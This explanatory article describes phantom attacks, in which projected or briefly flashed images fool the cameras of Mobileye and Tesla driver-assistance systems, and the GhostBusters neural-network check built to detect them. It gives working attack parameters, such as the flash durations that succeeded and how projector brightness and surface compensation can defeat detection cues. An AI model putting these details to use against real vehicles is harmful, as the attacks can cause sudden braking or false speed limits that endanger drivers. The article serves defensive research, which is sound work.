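# Detecting phantom objects in driver-assistance cameras with an ensemble of neural networks

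## What phantom objects are and why cars react to them

Advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) are car software that warns, brakes or steers based on sensor data. Some only inform the driver, for example by displaying the current speed limit or sounding a tone when the car drifts out of its lane. Others act on the controls, such as automatic emergency braking, which stops the car when a collision looks imminent and the driver has not reacted. The European Union has required it in new passenger cars since July 2024. Since July 2026 it must also respond to pedestrians and cyclists, according to Infostart's *Fantomfékezés, avagy amikor túl jó egy autó biztonsági rendszere* (2026).

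Engineers rank driving automation from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 a person does all the driving and the system gives warnings or intervenes briefly. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Most of the early research on phantom objects concerns two products. The Mobileye 630 PRO is a camera with a small display that owners add to their cars, and it only gives alerts (level 0). Tesla's Autopilot steers and brakes (level 2).

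Cars carry several kinds of sensor because each has limits. A camera records shape, colour and the text on signs, but a single frame does not measure distance directly. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves but gives only a coarse outline. Ultrasonic sensors work over a few metres and mostly help with parking. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. Multi-sensor fusion combines data from these sensors into one picture of the surroundings.

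A driver-assistance system processes a camera frame through several layers of software before deciding whether to brake. The first layer cleans the raw data and aligns it in space and time. The second is the object detector, a neural network that finds and labels objects such as signs, cars and pedestrians. Another layer estimates what each object is doing, for instance whether a car in the next lane is about to pull over. Decision software then turns these estimates into a driving action. In emergency braking, according to OKDiario's *Lo llaman el 'frenazo fantasma' y es bastante peligroso*, the system detects an obstacle, keeps recalculating the risk of collision, warns the driver by sight and sound, and brakes if the driver does nothing. Each layer relies on the output of the one before it, so if the detector reports a pedestrian who isn't there, the later layers still calculate the risk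 of hitting one.

### Phantoms and the threat model

A phantom is a depthless image, projected or shown on a screen, that a perception system mistakes for a real object, such as a person, a car or a road sign. Ben Nassi, Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel published the main study of the problem, *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020). It focuses on split-second phantoms, which appear for a fraction of a second, so people are unlikely to notice them. If a stop sign flashes during an advertisement on a digital billboard, a driver may see only the advertisement, but a camera may capture the sign in a few frames, which can be enough for the system to treat it as real.

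The study's threat model assumes an attacker who has no access to the car, its software or its internal network, but who has either a projector, possibly on a drone, or control of an internet-connected billboard near a road. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues write in *Phantom of the ADAS*, the web page that accompanies the study, that the equipment costs a few hundred dollars and that the attack takes no special expertise or knowledge of the car's neural networks. Earlier attacks with stickers or altered signs required someone to go to the spot and leave an object there. A projection leaves no physical evidence once the projector is off, though a dashcam or the car's own cameras might have recorded it.

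This model excludes attacks from inside the car. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, inserted fake stop signs into the video stream between a car's camera and its driver-assistance computer. The car may react in the same way, but their attacker already has access to its network.

Phantom attacks are also distinct from what drivers call phantom braking, where a car brakes for no visible reason and nobody has tried to deceive it. Infostart names a shadow on the road or the edge of a tunnel entrance as typical triggers, and describes a car that braked to a standstill on the approach to a motorway tunnel. The car behind avoided a collision only because it had emergency braking too. *Drivers in France take legal action over 'phantom braking'* (Topalidou, 2026) reports that eleven drivers have filed a legal complaint, and one describes a car that stopped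 suddenly on a motorway at 100 km/h. In the United States, the road-safety regulator investigated the same complaint about Teslas, and Gizmodo quotes an owner whose car reacted to the shadow of a bird. These incidents were unintended, but they give an idea of what a deliberate false detection could do.

When work on phantoms began, nobody had reported physical attacks on driver-assistance systems outside research. According to the abstract of an early version of the Ben-Gurion study, posted in January 2020 (IACR, 2020), this was because attackers risked exposure by going to the scene. It argued that projectors and hacked billboards remove much of that risk.

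### The tests on Mobileye

The first experiments concerned warnings. In *MobilBye*, Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues (2019) projected a traffic sign from a portable projector mounted on a drone and found that a Mobileye device recognized the sign as real.

A fuller account followed in Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera Using a Projector*. The researchers drove a Renault Captur with a Mobileye 630 PRO at about 25 km/h in a straight line while a projector displayed a speed-limit sign on a white screen. They then varied one property at a time:

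- Size: the device missed signs less than 16 cm across. It picked up larger ones at distances of roughly 5 to 16 m.
- Time: 100 ms of projection was enough. Shorter flashes failed, which the researchers attribute to the frame rate of the camera.
- Light: with 20 drives for every hour of the day, the projection worked at all hours, and best in the evening and at night.
- Colour: the device accepted every wrong colour scheme, including a black-and-white sign.
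- Shape: it rejected all seven wrong shapes, among them a triangle, a star and an arrow.

The researchers also projected 21 speed limits, most of which no road authority uses. The device displayed a limit for six of them, and in five of those cases it showed a different, more common number (69 became 60, and 88 became 80). The device therefore seems to have matched what the camera saw to a fixed set of known signs, with some tolerance. The researchers conclude that such signs mislead the device, but it displayed no limit for the other 15.

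In the final test, a drone projected a 90 km/h sign beside a city street with a 30 km/h limit, and the Mobileye display showed 90. Since the product only informs the driver, any harm would have depended on the driver believing the display.

### The tests on Tesla

A car on Autopilot can react to a phantom by itself. The Ben-Gurion group projected the figure of a pedestrian onto a closed road and drove a Tesla Model X with hardware 2.5 (HW 2.5) towards it, with cruise control set at 18 mph. The car displayed the figure as a pedestrian, braked and slowed to 14 mph. The group had intended to use a drone, but local flight rules kept drones away from roads, so the projector stayed on the ground. The run does not show how often a car would react this way.

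A separate experiment measured how long a phantom has to be visible for a car to recognise it. The group set up a white screen 2 m in front of a Model X and projected 24 videos of a stop sign at 24 frames per second. In the first video, the sign appeared for one frame (about 41 ms) every second, shifting one frame later within the second each time. In the second video it appeared for two frames, and so on up to a full second. The car recognised every stop sign shown for longer than ten frames, or 416 ms.

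That result is less certain than "always" suggests, because the design gave longer phantoms fewer starting positions. An 11-frame sign appeared 14 times, and a 24-frame sign only once. If each video ran once, the perfect score above 416 ms is based on 105 appearances, all on a clean white screen at close range. This is good evidence that half a second is enough under favourable conditions, but only weak evidence about a busy road.

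The best-known demonstration used a newer Tesla Model X with hardware 3 (HW 3). Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, inserted a stop sign into the upper left corner of a McDonald's advertisement from YouTube for 500 ms. They played the advertisement on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road, as a stand-in for a hacked billboard. The car approached on Autopilot, identified the sign and stopped in the road. A television in the car's path is an easier target for the camera than a billboard off to the side of the road, and the paper gives no count of failed attempts.

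The group's web page gives a different figure, 125 ms for a stop sign, for what looks like the same experiment. The most likely explanation is that the page mixed up the Tesla and the Mobileye device. Schneier on Security's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* reproduces an October 2020 press report that images shown for 0.42 seconds reliably deceived the Tesla, while images shown for an eighth of a second (125 ms) deceived the Mobileye device. Alternatively, a Tesla may sometimes have responded to a three-frame flash, which also lasts 125 ms at 24 frames per second. For reliable recognition by the Tesla, only the 416 ms figure is supported by a described experiment.

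If a car ignored anything that appeared for less than half a second, it would brake later for some real hazards. At 100 km/h, a car covers nearly 12 m in 416 ms. Rain, motion blur or a passing lorry can also hide a real pedestrian in all but a few frames, and the car would be slower to brake in those cases.

Both companies rejected the idea that the researchers had found a fault. Mobileye replied that its system had seen an image of a street sign and that this was good enough. That standard is defensible for a device that only displays speed limits, but it is a poor one for a car that brakes. Tesla first replied that the researchers had changed the car's internal configuration to switch on an experimental stop-sign feature. This makes the early stop-sign results weaker evidence about customers' cars at the time, but it doesn't affect the result that a car braked for a projected pedestrian.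 In a later message, quoted in WIRED's *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, Tesla said that Autopilot was meant only for an attentive driver with hands on the wheel. Such a driver could cancel an unwanted stop, though perhaps not before the car behind had to react.

### Why a detector accepts a flat image

Nassi and colleagues attribute the error to how developers train object detectors. Developers label the pedestrians, cars and signs in images of real roads, then adjust the network until it finds those objects reliably. The network learns to match features, and a projected pedestrian has the same outline, edges, proportions and colours as a filmed one. The training images contain no projections labelled "fake", so nothing in training penalises the network for accepting one. The group's example is Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that marks the people in advertising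 photographs as pedestrians. A human observer uses the surroundings (the figure is part of a poster) and some sense of what a projection looks like, neither of which was part of the detector's task.

On this account, phantoms fool the detector because it behaves as it was trained to, not because of a programming mistake that a line of code could fix. A remedy has to supply what the training left out.

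The behaviour of commercial products partly supports the explanation. The Mobileye device rejected wrong shapes but accepted wrong colours, as one would expect if it matched mainly by outline. An accidental case also fits. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020) records a Tesla that slowed and stopped for a restaurant's roadside logo. But the researchers could not inspect either company's networks or training data, so the explanation remains a plausible inference for these products.

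### Why radar and ultrasound did not overrule the camera

The Model X in these tests had a forward-facing radar and a set of ultrasonic sensors. A projection on asphalt returns no radar echo resembling a pedestrian's, so the camera and the depth sensors must have given conflicting readings, and the car acted on the camera's.

Nassi and colleagues believe that this was "probably the result of a 'better safe than sorry' policy". If only one sensor reports a pedestrian, braking loses a few seconds or risks a collision from behind, but driving on may kill somebody, so a designer would have the car trust the camera. This is the researchers' guess, which Tesla has not confirmed. The same behaviour could arise without such a policy. Radar cannot read a sign, so the software that handles stop signs may never have used radar data. The tests do not distinguish between these explanations.

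In either case, there is a good reason not to dismiss an object the camera detects just because radar does not detect it. Radar software commonly discards echoes from stationary things, because bridges, signposts and parked cars produce them constantly. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of how emergency vehicle lights disturb object detectors, cites Teslas that crashed into parked emergency vehicles their radar had not detected, but does not settle the cause. If radar can miss a fire engine, the lack of a radar detection is weak evidence that no pedestrian is there. Lidar measures shape in much more detail, but an attacker may also try to create a phantom that several sensors detect.

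### Signs that the car remembers

A phantom that appears for half a second could affect a car for much longer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on the sign-recognition functions of four commercial car models, using stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car no longer needs to react to it, for instance because the car has passed the sign's position. They call this spatial memorisation. It is useful when, for example, a lorry blocks the view of a real stop sign just before the junction, because the car should still stop.

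When a car remembers the signs it detects, an attacker has a better chance of making it accept a fake sign and a worse chance of hiding a real one. Suppose a car gets ten looks at a fake sign and has a 20% chance of accepting it at each look. Without memory, the car would register the sign only now and then. With memory, one acceptance is enough, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An attack that hides a real sign has to work at every look. If it has an 80% chance each time, its chance of working all ten times is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Real looks are not independent, as this example assumes, but Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a fuller model. They find that making a sign appear is never harder than hiding one, and that the success rates can differ by more than 90 percentage points.

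A split-second phantom may therefore affect a car for longer than it is displayed. If the system accepts the sign once, the car may keep treating it as real after the billboard has returned to its advertisement. An authenticity check would then have to identify the sign as fake before it enters the system's memory, or be able to remove it afterwards. However, Wang and colleagues studied attacks with physical patches and posters, so their evidence does not show that this happens with images flashed on a screen. Cars also differ in how long a sign must be visible before they react. Peri and Wool put the time needed for a fake stop sign to stop a vehicle at about 2.5 seconds, five times as long as the phantom that stopped the Tesla was shown.

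### What has changed since 2020

The Tesla and Mobileye experiments date from about 2019 to 2021. Tesla has since removed radar from its models and disabled it in cars that already had it, as Karpus (2025) reports in *Lidar or camera?*, and Gizmodo notes that Tesla has also removed the ultrasonic sensors. In the experiments, the depth sensors did not overrule the camera. In a car without those sensors, any protection against phantoms has to come from the images.

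Newer driver-assistance systems may judge depth better. In March 2025 Karpus described a test in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a wall painted to look like the road ahead. InsideEVs covered a similar test with two vehicles. A Model Y with the older hardware 3 did not detect the wall, but a Cybertruck with hardware 4 and version 13 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software showed it on its screen early and stopped without help. A painted wall is the reverse of a phantom, since it is a real obstacle that looks like empty road, but both depend on a camera system mistaking a flat picture for a scene with depth. The Cybertruck had both newer cameras and newer software, so the test cannot show which made the difference. Neither test involved a projected pedestrian or a sign flashed for half a second.

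Researchers still consider the weakness unsolved. *Synthesizing and Deploying 2D Image Spoofing Attacks Against Vision-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Cheng, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for producing test data because single-camera driving systems remain vulnerable to flat images. A review, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), lists fake pedestrians, vehicles and speed limits on electronic displays among the current attacks. Neither paper reports a new measurement on a production car, so the 416 ms threshold is best treated as specific to one Tesla model of that period.

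### How to score a check for phantoms

One countermeasure leaves the detector unchanged and adds an authenticity check, a second stage that judges whether a detected object is physically real. GhostBusters, the check that the Ben-Gurion group proposed along with its attacks, does this with four small neural networks and a fifth that combines their outputs. Evaluating any such check requires a few standard measures, all of which use "positive" to mean "phantom".

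The check gives each object a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the object looks more like a phantom. It flags an object as a phantom if the score reaches the decision threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of phantoms that the check flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real objects that it wrongly flags.

Take four phantoms with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and five real objects with scores of 0.70, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Three different thresholds give these results:

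| Threshold | Phantoms flagged | Real objects flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Raising the threshold means the check wrongly rejects fewer real objects but lets more phantoms through. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the check separates phantoms from real objects across all thresholds. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold changes, and the area below it equals the chance that a randomly chosen phantom scores higher than a randomly chosen real object. The example has 20 pairs of a phantom and a real object, and the phantom scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUC is 0.90. A perfect check has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

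If the check misses a phantom, the car is as vulnerable as it was without the check, but a false positive labels a real stop sign or person as fake, and the car could then ignore it.

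## The four aspects of an object that the experts examine

An authenticity check needs some feature of the image that differs between a phantom and a real object. The Ben-Gurion group looked for such features by comparing hundreds of phantoms with pictures of real objects, and found seven. *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), a patent application that describes the GhostBusters design, gives a reason for each:

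- Size: a phantom may be larger or smaller than the real thing, like a speed-limit sign that is not a regulation size.
- Angle: a flat sign looks more or less skewed depending on where it appears in the frame. If a projector hits a wall at a slant, the skew may not match the position.
- Focus: a projector gives a sharp picture only over a certain range of distances, so parts of the picture blur on a slanted or lumpy surface.
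- Context: a sign may have no post, or a pedestrian may float above the ground.
- Surface: bricks or leaves may show through the object.
- Light: the object may be too bright for the time of day, or for a place in the shade.
- Depth: the object may lack the three-dimensional shape it ought to have.

The group built experts for context, surface, light and depth. Size is hard to use with one camera because an object's size in the image, in pixels, equals the camera's focal length (also in pixels) times the object's real size, divided by its distance. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a 75 cm sign at 20 m is 37.5 pixels wide, and so is a sign half that size at 10 m. *Gamma-from-Mono* (Elazab, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) describes the same ambiguity for heights above the road. A size check would have caught some of the group's own phantoms, since the Mobileye device accepted signs not much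 more than 16 cm across, but it requires the object's distance. The patent application suggests using two cameras facing the same way.

Angle and focus are also imperfect cues, because many projectors can correct a slanted picture, and motion, rain or a dirty lens can blur a real sign. GhostBusters can still use these cues to some extent, since skew and blur remain visible in the colour crop its surface expert receives.

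The January 2020 predecessor of GhostBusters used only context, surface and reflected light, and Nassi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 for it. Later that year they added depth, the only one of the four aspects that requires more than one frame. That score leaves little room for improvement on similar data, so the main reason to add a fourth expert is to catch phantoms that the other three would miss.

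Each expert is a small convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters across a whole image. The software prepares a different 128×128-pixel picture for each expert, and this preparation determines which aspect the expert can examine. A combiner then uses the experts' embeddings to classify the object as real or phantom.

### Context

The context expert judges whether a sign would make sense in a given place, without access to the sign itself. The software crops the frame to a region around the detected object, typically one ninth of the frame's area. It rescales the crop to 128×128 pixels in full colour and blanks out a 45×45 square in the centre.

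The group trained this expert on crops from ordinary road scenes. In some crops, the blanked-out area covered a real sign, and others came from places with no sign. The network therefore learns not what a phantom looks like but where signs usually stand, such as on a roadside post, and where they don't, such as in the sky or the middle of a lane.

Earlier work in computer vision used this approach. *On the Importance of Visual Context for Data Augmentation in Scene Understanding* (2018) trained a network on pictures with the object masked out and found that the surroundings reveal the object's category to some extent. Sun and Jacobs (2017), in *Seeing What Is Not There*, used almost the same training method as GhostBusters to find street corners that lacked a kerb ramp. They noted that the method can also find objects that are out of place, which get a high score from an object detector and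 a low one from the context network.

Sun and Jacobs warned that if the blanks in the two kinds of training picture differ in size, such a network may simply learn the sizes. It may also learn to detect artefacts along a blank's edges. They gave both kinds of picture similar blanks, then trained a second network to produce the same output with and without the blank. Its two outputs differed by 0.041 on average, compared with 2.27 for the original network. GhostBusters uses a blank of fixed size, which removes the size problem but creates a different one.

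Suppose the frame measures 1920×1080 pixels and the crop keeps its proportions. The crop is then 640×360 pixels, and the blank covers about 225×127 pixels of the original frame. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the blank hides an area 3.8 m high at a distance of 30 m. If it were centred on a road sign, it would cover the sign and all but the lowest part of its post. The application gives a missing post as an example of a suspicious context, but at 30 m the expert could hardly tell whether the sign had a post. At 10 m the blank hides an area only 1.3 m high, and most of the post is visible.

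Context doesn't help identify a phantom that appears where a real sign could be, such as at sign height on a wall beside the road. It can also make real signs look fake when they are in unusual places, like a temporary sign at roadworks or a stop sign held by a school crossing guard. Context is probably even less useful for pedestrians, because a person can be almost anywhere near a road.

### How projected light combines with a surface

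A simple model explains both the surface cue and the light cue. For each point on a surface, and for each colour:

captured light = reflectance × (ambient light + projected light)

Reflectance is the share of incoming light that the surface reflects, from 0 to 1. Ambient light is all the light that does not come from the projector. A projector can only add light, so the projected light is never negative.

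*Optical Adversarial Attack* (Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan, 2021) uses a fuller model, in which the projector's brightness is not proportional to its input and its green light, for example, can also affect the camera's red reading. The projector's input must still lie between zero and full power, and the projector still cannot remove the background light.

The effect is clearest in dark areas. To show black letters, a projector sends no light to that part of the wall, so the letters look as bright as the wall outside the projection. *End-to-end Projector Photometric Compensation* (2019) points out that a projector leaks some light even when its input is black, so the letters may look brighter still. On a real sign, the letters are dark because black paint reflects little light. If white paint reflects 80% of the light and black paint 5%, the white areas are 16 times as bright as the black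 ones, whatever the ambient light. For a phantom on an evenly coloured wall, the ratio is (ambient + projected) ÷ ambient, which depends heavily on how bright the ambient and projected light are.

Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *SLAP*, give figures that allow a comparison. A projector with an output of 2,000 lumens puts 2,000 lux on one square metre (lux measures the light falling on a surface). The model then gives these contrasts:

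| Conditions | Ambient light (lux) | Phantom, brightest to darkest | Real sign, brightest to darkest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcast sunrise or sunset | 40 | 51 | 16 |
| Clear sunrise or sunset | 400 | 6 | 16 |
| Office | 500 | 5 | 16 |
| Sunny day | 18,000 | 1.1 | 16 |

The phantom almost disappears in strong daylight but has more contrast than a painted sign in near darkness. At about 133 lux the two have equal contrast, so contrast alone would not distinguish them.

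Projections can still work in daylight, especially small ones. Halving the width and height of a projector's picture makes the light on the surface four times as strong. This helps explain why the small signs in the Mobileye experiments worked at all hours, though best in the evening and at night.

Headlights have the same effect as other ambient light. Suppose a car's headlights put 50 lux on a wall at 20 m in the dark. At 10 m they put roughly 200 lux there, because the light spreads over a quarter of the area. The phantom's contrast falls from 41 to 11 as the car approaches, while a real sign gets brighter and keeps its contrast. But headlights don't necessarily erase a projection. When Lovisotto and colleagues drove a car with its headlights on towards a real stop sign, in about 120 lux of ambient light, the pattern they had projected onto the sign still disrupted detection.

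Bricks and leaves show through a projected image because each material reflects a certain fraction of the light that hits it. If bricks reflect 25% and the mortar between them 50%, the mortar is twice as bright as the bricks in an evenly lit white area. A stronger projector brightens both but doesn't change the ratio. The fraction also depends on the light's colour. Leaves absorb most red light, so a red border looks dark on a hedge. Lovisotto and colleagues found that most colours they projected onto the red part of a stop sign came out reddish.

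A projector can partly cancel a surface's pattern by sending less light to the pale parts. Projector engineers call this photometric compensation, and *Setup-Independent Full Projector Compensation* (2026) describes a series of methods for textured surfaces and ambient light. Because the projector's range is limited, hiding the mortar requires it to dim the image's white areas to the brightness the bricks can reflect and raise its black areas to the brightness of mortar lit only by ambient light. In the example, with 40 lux of ambient light, this cuts the contrast from 51 to about 25. The pattern remains where hiding it would take more light than the projector can produce, and *CompenHR* (2023) reports clipping artefacts of this kind.

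The model does not apply to a television or a digital billboard, because the camera captures light the screen itself emits, plus a small reflection of the surroundings. The screen has no brick or leaf pattern beneath the image, and a good one can show dark letters next to bright ones. The surface and light cues therefore have a weaker physical basis for the billboard attack than for projections.

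### Surface

The surface expert receives a tight, full-colour crop of the detected object, rescaled to 128×128 pixels. The group trained it on real and projected signs, from which it can learn that a sign's face normally has a few even areas of colour, and that brick lines or leaf shapes across the symbol suggest a projection.

This expert has less surface detail to use when an object is farther away. A row of bricks with its mortar is about 75 mm high. With a camera focal length of 1,000 pixels, the row covers nearly 4 pixels at 20 m but fewer than 2 beyond about 40 m, which is too few to show the mortar lines. Enlarging the crop to 128×128 cannot restore them. A phantom's surface may therefore look convincing from far away but suspicious close up.

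The cue fails on smooth, pale surfaces, such as a plastered wall or the side of a white van. Gnanasambandam and colleagues found that projections work well on fabric and other rough materials but badly on shiny or strongly coloured objects. A surface can be rough enough to scatter light well and still have no visible pattern.

Real signs can also look wrong. Stickers, dirt and snow change the reflectance, and the shadow of a tree changes the ambient light. The camera records only the product of reflectance and light, so a real sign with leaf-shaped shadows on it can resemble a sign projected onto real leaves. The expert has to learn to distinguish the two by finer details, such as the soft edges of a shadow.

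### Light

The light expert receives another tight crop, in which each pixel keeps only the largest of its red, green and blue values. A white pixel of (200, 200, 200) and a strong red one of (200, 20, 20) both become 200, whereas averaging would give 200 and 80. Taking the maximum removes much of the contrast between a sign's red border and its white centre, and the result depends more on how much light reaches the camera from each part.

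The network is supposed to learn the difference between how paint on a sign reflects light and how a projection on a wall does. Many road signs also have a retroreflective coating that sends headlight beams back towards the car, so at night they light up when the headlights reach them. A phantom gets most of its light from the projector, so its brightness depends much less on where the car is.

However, the picture does not record absolute light levels, because a camera adjusts its exposure to the scene. The same pixel value can stand for very different amounts of light at noon and at night. Lovisotto and colleagues noticed that a camera needed a few frames to settle after a projection appeared. A split-second phantom may therefore look unusually bright or dark in its first frames, and an expert trained mainly on images from a settled camera might produce different results for those frames.

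Some real signs emit light, such as electronic speed limit signs above motorways, so to this expert they may look more like phantoms than painted signs. A phantom on a billboard screen may also look like a real sign, because an attacker can adjust its brightness to suit the time of day.

The patent application mentions a more active test, in which the car shines a light on the object, for example with a flash. Under the light model, this could work because subtracting a frame taken without the flash from one taken with it, at the same exposure, cancels the ambient and projected light and leaves reflectance × flash. The difference still shows a real sign, but only a bare wall if the sign was projected. The flash would have to be strong enough to register at a distance, and the two frames would have to line up even though the car is moving. The light expert in GhostBusters relies instead on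 the light already present.

### Depth from two frames

The depth expert uses optical flow, the estimated movement of each pixel between two consecutive video frames. As a car drives forward, nearby things move across the image faster than distant things that lie in the same direction. The flow therefore contains information about distance, even with one camera.

The software crops both frames to the area around the object, again typically one ninth of the frame, and applies a method that Gunnar Farnebäck published in 2003. The method describes the brightness around each pixel with a quadratic function, xᵀAx + bᵀx + c, where x is the position and A, b and c are numbers fitted to that part of the image. If the pattern moves by a displacement d, A stays the same and b changes from b₁ to b₂ = b₁ − 2Ad. Solving for the displacement gives:

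d = −½ A⁻¹(b₂ − b₁)

The formula works only where the brightness varies enough for A to have an inverse. A blank wall or clear sky has nothing to track, so the method has to rely on neighbouring areas. A smooth wall can therefore make the flow around the phantom unreliable, in addition to making the surface expert's task harder.

The software then turns the flow into a colour picture. The formula for the angle in the patent application omits a term from a square root, so it has no value for any movement that is mainly vertical. A sample program from OpenCV, a widely used library of computer-vision software, contains the standard version. For a pixel that moves by vₓ horizontally and vᵧ vertically:

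angle = atan2(vᵧ, vₓ) + π

hue = angle × 180 ÷ 2π

The function atan2 gives the direction of movement in radians. The second line converts this angle to degrees and halves it to get the hue, because OpenCV stores hue on a scale of 0 to 180. Saturation is always 255, the maximum. In GhostBusters, brightness represents the speed of the movement, m = √(vₓ² + vᵧ²), which the software scales so that the slowest pixel in the crop gets 0 and the fastest gets 255.

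This scaling makes the picture largely independent of the car's speed. If the car goes twice as fast, all the movements roughly double and the brightness stays about the same. But when the car stands still, for example at a junction, the true movements are close to zero and the scaling stretches random errors over the full range of brightness, so this expert is of little use.

### A worked example of parallax

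Parallax is the difference in apparent movement between things at different distances. Suppose a car moves at 10 m/s and its camera records 30 frames per second, so the car advances 0.333 m between frames. The camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels. A real sign stands 20 m ahead and 3 m to the side, so its horizontal offset from the centre of the image is 1,000 × 3 ÷ 20, or 150 pixels. In the next frame, the sign is 19.667 m ahead and its offset is 152.5 pixels.

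Now consider a building 60 m ahead in the same line of sight, and compare both with a wall at 20 m onto which somebody has projected a sign:

| Object | Distance ahead | Distance to the side | Offset in frame 1 | Offset in frame 2 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real sign | 20 m | 3 m | 150.0 px | 152.5 px | 2.5 px |
| Building behind it | 60 m | 9 m | 150.0 px | 150.8 px | 0.8 px |
| Projected sign | 20 m | 3 m | 150.0 px | 152.5 px | 2.5 px |
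| Wall right next to the projection | 20 m | 3 m | 150.0 px | 152.5 px | 2.5 px |

The real sign moves about three times as fast as the building, so the flow changes abruptly at the sign's edge. The projected sign moves with the wall around it. The flow across the wall rises smoothly, from 2.5 pixels at the sign to 3.4 pixels at a point 4 m to the side, with no jump at the sign's edge. The sign itself moves 2.5 pixels in both cases, so its speed alone cannot distinguish a real sign from a projected one.

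### Why signs are harder than pedestrians

A real sign is almost as flat as a projected one, so the depth expert depends on a gap between the sign and whatever is behind it, not on relief inside the outline. A sign on a post in front of a distant building has such a gap. A real sign fixed to a wall does not, and it appears to move with the wall exactly as a projection would, so the other experts have to tell them apart.

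A pedestrian has more depth to detect. The body stands clear of the background, and one arm may be closer to the camera than the other. A projection of the same person is flat and moves with the wall or the road. Depth differences within the body help only at short range, however. At longer range, the gap between the person and the background is more useful. With the car and camera from the worked example, if two parts of a pedestrian differ in distance by 30 cm, their shifts differ by less than 0.1 pixels at 20 m ahead and 3 m to the side. At 5 m ahead, the difference is almost 5 pixels.

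That gap is also hard to measure when the person is straight ahead, because objects near the direction of travel barely move in the image. Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above the road and a real pedestrian stands directly ahead at 20 m. A point on the body 1 m above the ground shifts by 0.42 pixels per frame, while the road along the same line of sight, 60 m away, shifts by 0.14. The difference is 0.28 pixels, compared with 1.7 pixels for the roadside sign and the building. GhostBusters compares consecutive frames. Comparing frames a third of a second apart would give shifts of 5.0 and 1.5 pixels, which are much easier to distinguish, but the car would have to wait for the later frame.

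Another way to detect a figure projected onto the road is to compensate for the road's own movement first. Elazab and colleagues align two frames so that the road surface coincides. The movement left over depends on a point's height above the road divided by its distance from the camera, and is zero for the road itself. *MonoPP* (2024) shows the same effect in consecutive frames from a car, where higher objects keep more of their movement after alignment. A pedestrian projected flat onto the asphalt has no height and should disappear from the leftover flow, while a real one should remain. Neither study tested phantoms. GhostBusters passes the flow to its network without this alignment, and the group trained the network on signs, so the expected advantage for pedestrians is inferred from geometry, not measured.

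### Why one frame is not enough for depth

A simpler design would use a neural network that estimates depth from a single camera image. Such networks are much better now than in 2020, but they can make the same mistake as the object detector because they infer depth from familiar patterns, and a good picture of a pedestrian contains the patterns of a solid body.

In *The 3D Mirage*, Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025) collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements that look three-dimensional. All six single-image depth models they tested predicted relief on flat surfaces. Cropping away the surroundings made the estimates less stable. In one driving scene, a model correctly predicted a flat road from the whole picture but predicted solid obstacles from the decorated part alone. This matters for an authenticity check that works on crops.

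Matching two views is more reliable than estimating depth from one image. In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 617 real images of illusions, including printed pictures and videos replayed on screens. They measured disparity, the shift of a point between a left and a right camera image. The best single-image model was wrong by more than 5 pixels for about 25% of pixels, even after they corrected its scale using the true depths. For five methods that matched the two images, the share was between 2.6% and 6.5%. It was about 37% for two newer models that combine matching with learned expectations about scenes, which suggests that these expectations can override the geometry.

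Optical flow also matches two views, but they are from different times. If an object moves between frames, the measured shift combines its own movement with parallax. A pedestrian crossing the road 20 m ahead at 1.4 m/s shifts by about 2.3 pixels per frame, nearly as much as the roadside sign in the example. A projected video of a walking person could produce the same shift against the wall, and the flow would show a jump at the figure's edge even though the figure has no depth.

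## How the experts are combined and what the ensemble achieved

None of the four experts can handle every case alone, so GhostBusters leaves the verdict to the combiner, which receives information from all four.

### From the experts to a verdict

The experts share one layout, which *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* describes layer by layer. The first three layers apply 16, 32 and 64 filters, while the picture shrinks from 128×128 values to 64×64 and then 32×32. Further layers reduce the result to 16 numbers, then 4, then 2. The last two are the expert's own answer, one for "phantom" and one for "real".

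The combiner receives each expert's embedding, which is the output of the layer before the one that produces the expert's answer, rather than the answer itself. The software joins the four embeddings end to end. With four numbers from each expert, the joined vector has 16 numbers. The combiner turns it into a yes or no, or into a score for how likely the object is to be a phantom.

The Ben-Gurion group uses embeddings because they keep more detail than an expert's final answer. Four yes-or-no answers can form only 2⁴ = 16 patterns, and a combiner given only these answers would have to give every object with the same pattern the same verdict.

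For example, the depth expert could give a 50:50 answer because the car is waiting at a junction, or because the sign is on a wall, where a real sign and a projection move alike. Its embedding could differ between the two cases, so the combiner could learn to ignore depth at the junction and rely on the surface embedding at the wall. This example is hypothetical, since nobody chose what the four numbers stand for and they need not match anything a person could name.

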